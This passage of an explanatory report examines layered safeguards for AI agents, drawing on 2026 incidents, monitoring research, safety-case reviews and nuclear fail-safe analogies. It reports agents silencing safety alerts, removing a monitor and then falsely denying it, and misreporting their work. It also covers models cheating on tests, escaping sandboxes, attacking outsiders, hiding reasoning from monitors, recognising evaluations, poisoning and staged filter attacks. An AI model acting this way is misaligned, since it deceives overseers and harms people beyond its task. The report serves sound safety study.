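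Buying the monitor from another company would only partly solve this, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Bengio and colleagues report research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave in response to certain prompts, whatever the model's size. If the same documents entered the training data of both an agent and its monitor, a single prompt could affect both.

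Improving one safeguard can also weaken another. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training to make a model safer, it may learn to leave that reasoning out while still misbehaving, and the monitor would then miss the misbehaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar conflict in products that let a model look things up. The documents it finds can make its answers more accurate, but they can also contain instructions from an attacker.

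Human reviewers depend on the monitor because they usually see only what it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 95% of those. Together they catch 76%, and even perfect reviewers could not catch more than 80%. Random samples like OpenAI's 5% can help with the cases the monitor misses, provided that whoever or whatever reads them can recognise the problem.

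### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Agents, monitors and alerts also run on the same computer systems, and agents now do much of the engineering work on those systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary coding work weakened the monitoring.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running the GPT-6.1 Sol model to prepare some test tasks, and told it not to post messages in the company's Slack. The agent decided the instruction also covered automatic safety alerts, and suppressed them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. On 6 October an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, despite instructions never to disable it. When the user asked, the agent wrongly denied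 having removed it.

Both agents had considered keeping the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The agents that decided to bypass the safeguard without authorisation were the ones it was meant to monitor.

A second agent was involved each time but did not prevent the bypass. In the Slack case, a helper agent at first warned against silencing the alerts, but carried out the order when the lead agent reversed its decision. In the Astra case, the lead agent passed on a looser version of the monitoring requirement, and both agents then treated that version as permission. The agents were no more independent of each other than a junior officer who defers to a senior one, or two people reading the same ambiguous checklist.

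Neither run stopped automatically. From outside, an alert system that an agent has silenced looks the same as one that has detected nothing. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off, so the company could watch the agent but not the work it had started. OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. The automatic shutdown would be the more important change, because a run would then stop when its monitoring was lost.

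The company says it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it and look for excuses to do so. Better instructions could help with a misunderstanding but would do little about such a tendency. In either case, permissions that blocked access to the monitoring settings would have prevented what the agents did.

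Similar behaviour occurs outside OpenAI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of coding agents, some from a public collection and some from its authors' own use. In 1.9% of the public sessions, an agent seriously weakened some form of monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would have about 190 such cases daily. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, an evaluation group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

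### Monitors that read internal activity

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out a harmful plan without writing it down, these monitors have to detect the plan from the model's actions alone.

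Lindsey leads a team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside models. The team's main aim used to be a full explanation of how models work, but it now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

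These monitors could still be valuable as a second line of defense because they use a different source of information, much as radar could check what the warning satellites reported. Something a model leaves out of its written reasoning may still appear in its internal activity. However, the check is only partly independent, because both kinds of evidence come from the same model and training can change both at once. Before counting the two monitors as separate layers, a developer would need to measure how often the internal monitor catches cases that the text monitor misses.

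### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests showed that Gemini fell short.

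Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers praised the safety case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it. They then built three "counter-cases", arguments that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence.

In one counter-case, the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, because nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. They also found that only two of the five stealth tests provided useful evidence for DeepMind's claim. As with safeguards, tests that share a weakness add less than the same number of independent ones. DeepMind also had no way to rule out that the model had done badly on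 purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging, though it had acknowledged this problem.

Another objection was that testing the finished product is not enough. Regulators in other safety-critical industries also look at how a company works. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that developers keep updating their models, so tests of one version may not apply to the next. A model used inside the company might also interfere with the software that tests it. A test score does not show whether managers will keep the safeguards in place under commercial pressure, or whether staff are competent to judge the results.

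OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model designed to work on tasks for long periods, and that the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests. Limiting use to staff and being able to pause it had served as a further safeguard when the tests were not enough.

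A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that models will behave better when watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore show fairly well which of two models is safer, even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both.

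The remaining counter-case challenged DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and that an AI model would face oversight at least as good. The reviewers cited two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost more than that in Britain alone. That one example is enough to show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, although an accident is weak evidence of how hard it would be to cause such a failure deliberately and keep it secret.

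The reviewers also argued that models are harder to oversee than employees. Models work faster and produce more than people can read, and thousands of copies with the same flaw can make the same mistake at once. If models also help write the monitors and tests used to judge later models, oversight of models comes to depend on models. DeepMind had listed several of these difficulties as possible objections but still expected its argument to hold in the near future.

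Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. If it was only research, some of the missing documents are easier to excuse. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have answered the criticisms in public. The objection about oversight is the hardest to dismiss, because DeepMind did not specify in the safety case who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. DeepMind's own tests also gave a reason for doubt. In one, models that tried to sway people's decisions succeeded without being noticed 35% to 56% of the time.

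## Human review as a safeguard on AI output

DeepMind's safety case left open who reviews a model's work and how quickly, and these questions matter most when people are about to act on that work. In 2026 the US military struck a school in Iran and nearly boarded a Chinese ship, in both cases after a series of people had accepted wrong information. The information about the ship was a chatbot's mistake, while the school strike involved an old database entry, and people still dispute how much AI contributed to that error.

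### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews gives the fullest summary of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence,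 found the mistake and called the operation off.

This account comes entirely from anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

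| Safeguard | What the people involved had in front of them | Why the error got through |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Intelligence about the manifest and the chatbot's answer | The analyst apparently accepted the answer |
| Any check before the report went out | Probably the finished text | Unknown, including whether anyone made such a check |
| Officers who received the report | A report in the usual format | They trusted reports of this kind and began to prepare |
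| The closer look before boarding | The intelligence behind the report | It did not get through |

The format of the flawed analysis probably mattered, because it apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officers expect such a product to rest on an analyst's own reading of the evidence, and nothing in the format would have shown them that this one did not. NORAD had a similar problem in 1980, when the messages it used to test its communication lines had the same format as a real attack warning.

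The chatbot also removed a possible cross-check. Someone who assesses public records and intercepted signals separately can use each to correct the other. Once the chatbot had merged them into one answer, a reader could easily have assumed that both supported it.

The last safeguard worked because officials went back to the underlying intelligence, but nobody has explained why they did so. The military had a sound final layer if a second look is routine before any boarding, but it was lucky if an officer just happened to be suspicious. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody knows which checks came earlier, so nobody can tell whether people skipped them or carried them out badly. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

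A source also told CNN that there had been other such errors in the intelligence community. A plan to board a Chinese ship gets more scrutiny than most reports, so smaller errors of the same kind may well have gone unnoticed.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

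The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Iran school strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a plan to delay its release, and Newsweek reported in late November that the findings were still unreleased. This account therefore relies mostly on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the Associated Press, although anyone can check the changes at the site in commercial satellite images.

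Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the school's building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 a US analyst noted the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

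Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. They remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. Like the crews at Minot who all believed their missiles were harmless, the reviewers shared a false belief, and each approval made the next reviewer less likely to question it.

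Two safeguards that might have used different information were weak. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Pentagon also keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other places that its forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, a former official in the office that was updating the lists, told the Associated Press that they were well known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the updates.

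The pace of the strikes made every check harder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and planners had only days to assess them after talks with Iran collapsed. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team 167 hours, or about seven days of nonstop work. The original team of ten could have split the work and finished in about 17 hours.

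A large number of targets also turns a small error rate into a likely disaster. Suppose one database entry in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that a list of 1,000 targets contains at least one error is

$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

### What AI contributed at Minab

US planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and helps staff process targets quickly. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and ranked targets during the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people made the final decisions about what to strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web.

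Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicated its software was at fault. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

Both accounts can be true. If the staff thought Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, and Palantir thought the staff were, then nobody was checking it.

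According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the military's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". It is unclear whether this platform was Maven. If the account is right, officials bypassed a safeguard to save time, and a better detector would not have stopped them.

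Palantir later added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. They could help if they can search systems like the one that held the 2019 note and if planners have to resolve warnings before they proceed.

### How often people miss a model's errors

Neither case gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many other outputs the same people checked correctly. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many of those errors people catch. Several teams did this with language models in 2025 and 2026.

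Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Half were offered correct advice, and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it shows that training did not prevent flawed advice from lowering scores, but not whether training reduced the effect.

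The effect was larger among members of the public answering reasoning puzzles. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave published three experiments in 2026 in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Across all three, people who consulted it followed about 73% of its wrong answers and overruled about 20%. In the 1990s, Skitka's students followed 65% of their aid's wrong instructions, so fluent chatbots do not seem to have reduced the problem.

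Shaw and Nave also found that a 30-second time limit made people less likely to overrule a wrong answer. Small payments for correct answers, with immediate feedback on each one, roughly doubled the rate at which people overruled the assistant, but people still accepted most wrong answers. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide in practice, since an intelligence analyst, for example, may never learn what a ship was carrying.

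Showing people where an answer comes from helps them judge it. In a 2025 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions, some with explanations and some with sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader something to compare the answer with, but the model's own explanation is not independent evidence, because a model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

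In a 2025 study by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Reviewers who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer might therefore do better to let reviewers reject an output with one click and have someone else correct it. The study also found that reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

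These experiments measured different tasks, and most participants had little at stake, so none of the percentages can be used as a failure rate for a military analyst. But together, the results make it unsafe to assume that an attentive person catches nearly everything.

### Approving what an agent does

People who supervise AI agents often approve each action before the agent takes it. Gaole He and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied whether people could intervene at each stage. People easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people could intervene while the agent carried it out.

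People approve requests less carefully, or at least less often, as they gain experience with a system. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure does not show how often they were wrong, since perfect reviewers would also approve 93% if 7% of the requests were bad. But few requests are likely to be bad, and someone who has approved hundreds in a row has little reason to read the next one. To measure reviewers' accuracy, a company would have to insert requests that it knew they should refuse, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

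Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This suits work that a programmer can undo, but interrupting the agent cannot recall an email it has already sent.

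A program can screen requests first, so that fewer reach a person. Anthropic built an AI classifier to do this and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier is a large improvement for a user who approves everything, but it could be worse than having someone read each request carefully before a risky operation.

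### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

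The article also contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks are more independent than joint ones, but both people may still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

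Making people aware of automation bias is the weakest of Article 14's requirements. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced only one kind of error, and the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training. The requirements for authority and a means of stopping the system have a better basis, since reviewers without them can't act on the errors they notice. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could train its reviewers and give them a stop button without measuring how many errors they catch.

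Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would have covered neither the ship report nor the strike on Minab.

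### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the words of the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

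The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, which few governments would want anyway. It does not cover the systems that detect an attack, assess it or recommend a response. Critics of the "human in the loop" standard argue that human control means little if AI supplies the evidence and sets the pace. By most estimates, a US president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming ones destroyed them. A president cannot examine raw sensor data in that time, so the person or system that summarises the data largely determines what the president is deciding.

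The ship incident supports this argument up to a point. People made every decision, including the one to prepare an armed boarding, but they were responding to a threat that a chatbot had invented. People also called off the boarding, because they had time to check again and could reach the original intelligence. Petrov had only minutes, but he too could check the computer's conclusion against the satellite's visual picture. A promise of human control is therefore much more useful if it also covers how much time people will have and their access to evidence that the AI has not processed.

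There is still a reasonable case for using AI in warning systems. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described in 2020 how AI could help warning systems find threats in large amounts of sensor data. A program could also look for signs that an alarm is false. In June 1980 officers needed minutes to determine that the missile numbers on their displays were inconsistent, which software could have done within seconds.

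Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test an AI warning system largely on simulations. Its reliability in an unexpected situation would be uncertain, and officers might still trust it more than they trusted the old system. Suppose the old system produces ten false alarms a year and officers wrongly believe one in 1,000, which makes 0.01 dangerous errors a year. A new system with one false alarm a year would reduce that to 0.001 if officers stayed equally sceptical. If they came to believe one false alarm in 50, there would be 0.02 dangerous errors a year, twice as many as with the old system.

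The risk is lower if the AI can question alarms but not raise them. A mistake by the AI could still lead officers to dismiss a real attack, which would be serious, but less so for a country whose submarines could retaliate later.

### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, want every nuclear-armed state to carry out a "fail-safe review", in which a government examines its own weapons, warning systems and command networks for ways that an accident, a false alarm, a cyberattack or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. The government then fixes the weaknesses it finds. A review that included AI would have to trace every point at which a model's output can reach a decision-maker, including ordinary intelligence reports like the one about the ship.

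In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to review the safeguards on US nuclear weapons. The commission finished its work in 1992, and the Navy later fitted its missile submarines with a device that requires a code from outside the submarine before the crew can launch. In December 2021 Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and their command systems.

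The proposal's main attraction is that it needs no treaty. A country that removes a cause of false alarms becomes safer even if its rivals do nothing, and it can do so without revealing its secrets to them. Secrecy is also the main weakness, because neither rivals nor the public can tell whether a review was thorough. Reviewers would also need some power to get faults corrected, which Sandia's experts lacked when they warned about the SRAM-A missile.

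## Which fail-safe design principles carry over to AI deployment

A fail-safe review can show where a model's output might lead to disaster, but someone then has to close the gap. Reactor and weapon engineers have methods for this, and AI developers have started to borrow them. The case for borrowing rests on five premises:

1. Designers can specify the harmful actions they want to prevent.
2. The system has a safe state, in which it can remain without causing the harm.
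3. Designers can make the safeguards independent of the AI model.
4. Tests represent real use.
5. The model does not work against its safeguards.

If all five conditions held, the older methods should protect an AI deployment about as well as they protect a reactor. But the conditions do not all hold even for reactors. Clean-water tests of the emergency sump did not represent a real pipe break, and the condenser valves at Fukushima had no position that was safe against both a leak and overheating.

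### Specifying what an agent may do

A general-purpose agent can cause harm in more ways than anyone can list. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each to see whether they would cheat. All five did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, bypassed network restrictions, probed the test software and targeted systems unrelated to the task.

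Designers can specify what is allowed and forbid everything else, so they don't have to list every prohibited action. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes an AISI test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders during simulated hacking tasks. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software its victims use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour became much less common when the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope.

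Anthropic's Siren test gives its Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of cases, across more than 1,700 scenarios. The rate was about 2% or lower when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

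An agent can still cause harm while staying within its permissions. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that permission to connect to a website covers everything the agent can do there, not only the operation the company intended. An agent allowed to download code from a site may also be able to upload code to it. Designers can therefore define an agent's permissions fairly well, but they cannot foresee every harmful use of those permissions.

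### Finding a safe state

Fail-safe design assumes that a system has a safe state to fall back to. A chatbot can do this easily by giving no answer. A coding agent can usually pause, although a half-finished database change may leave the data unusable. The assumption is weakest for agents that control a physical process, because the process continues when the agent stops. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where companies may use agents.

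Stopping an agent also may not stop the work it has started. OpenAI's agents have launched new work with the company's monitoring turned off, and that work would continue if OpenAI shut down only the agent. Developers therefore have to find a safe state for each task and for anything the agent has started elsewhere.

### Keeping safeguards independent of the model

Permissions come closest to being an independent control. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the computing infrastructure limits which files and network connections the agent can use, regardless of the model's output. Exame adds that Anthropic tells customers in its agent documentation not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control.

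A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on the model for its evidence, and recent models have more control over that evidence. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks that required it to alter its reasoning as instructed. Financial Express reports that on reasoning of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

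A monitor can ignore the reasoning and read only the agent's actions. AISI tested this too, in research it summarised on 2 December 2026 in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figures. In the least protected of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so its success rate over all runs was

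$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so these rates do not describe the released product. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full technical report, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected.

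### Whether tests represent real use

Unlike an emergency pump, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. AISI found that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. Suppose, though, that a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and in 10% of real ones, and that it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. In testing, its rate of misbehaviour would be

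$$0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.10 \approx 0.014$$

while in real use it would be about 0.091, more than six times as high.

In the best measurements so far, all six models in an OpenAI study respected warnings less often in the test than in similar real coding sessions (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

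The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen then tested this by experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right purpose substantially raised its score and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. Their real cases matched the test cases only roughly, and their sample was small, with six models from one company.

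So the size and direction of the error are unknown for most models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs that the model recognised a test were linked to a definite choice it made. The company did not say whether those choices were better or worse than the model's usual ones. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

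Models can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model thought nothing was real, which is sensible because a model can make the same mistake in real use.

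### When the protected system works against its safeguards

AI agents look for ways around obstacles, unlike the current that strong links must block in a damaged warhead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's AI auditors found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and used other people's credentials to finish a task.

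An AI agent can look for ways around its controls without a hostile motive. AISI does not think the models that cheated in its tests were trying to deceive anyone. A set-up error made one model's task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Designers have to guard against persistence as well as malice, because an agent that keeps trying routes is much more likely to find a hole than a random fault is.

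Training can reduce the problem. In the Siren test, Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest Claude models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. Although the rates fell sharply, the premise is still not true, and OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring as recently as October.

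### The intelligent-adversary objection

The usual argument for several layers of safeguards relies on multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that the holes in the layers line up by chance. That assumption is doubtful if the agent works against its safeguards or a skilled attacker uses the agent. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so that safeguards with nothing in common still fail together. A strong enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case a single very secure layer would be a better use of resources.

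The arithmetic depends on what the adversary can learn. Suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in ten. An attacker who finds out only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt, and can work on one layer at a time, the average is

$$10 + 10 + 10 = 30$$

In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI attacked a chatbot's filters in this staged way. On one set of dangerous requests, the filters had stopped every ordinary attack, but the staged attack succeeded 71% of the time.

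One commenter replied to OscarD that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one may have a flaw, and that they do not choose between one good barrier and many poor ones. OscarD answered that budgets force that choice. He also accepts that dissimilar layers help even when each is weak, and that a strong argument for a single layer may contain an unnoticed mistake. OscarD's objection therefore counts heavily against adding similar filters, but much less against adding a different kind of barrier.

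Nuclear forces have long guarded against insiders who know the safeguards and work behind them. Measures such as the two-person rule and codes held outside the crew ensure that no insider has everything needed to use a weapon. Later permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, also lock after a few wrong codes, which stops a thief from finding the code by trial and error. The equivalents for AI are keys that are never stored on the agent's computers, refusals that do not reveal which layer acted, and a lockout after repeated attempts.

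This reply is only partly reassuring. A second copy of the same model cannot fill the second role in a two-person rule, because whatever persuades one copy will probably persuade the other. Unlike a model, human insiders fear prison and can be in only one place at a time. A model that can find unknown flaws in software might also steal a key it was not given. Even the nuclear safeguards had gaps, including in the launch circuits of the Polaris missile.

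### Counterparts of the four weapon-safety principles

Each of the principles behind modern US warheads (isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence) has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

| Principle | Counterpart for an agent | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Limited permissions that the infrastructure enforces | In use, for example in Claude Code | A permission may allow more than its author intended |
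| Incompatibility | Authorisation that the model cannot produce | Approval prompts are in use, but a signed code for each dangerous action is a proposal | The agent may mislead the person who approves |
| Inoperability | Access that lapses when monitoring stops | Planned at OpenAI | Stopping may itself be unsafe |
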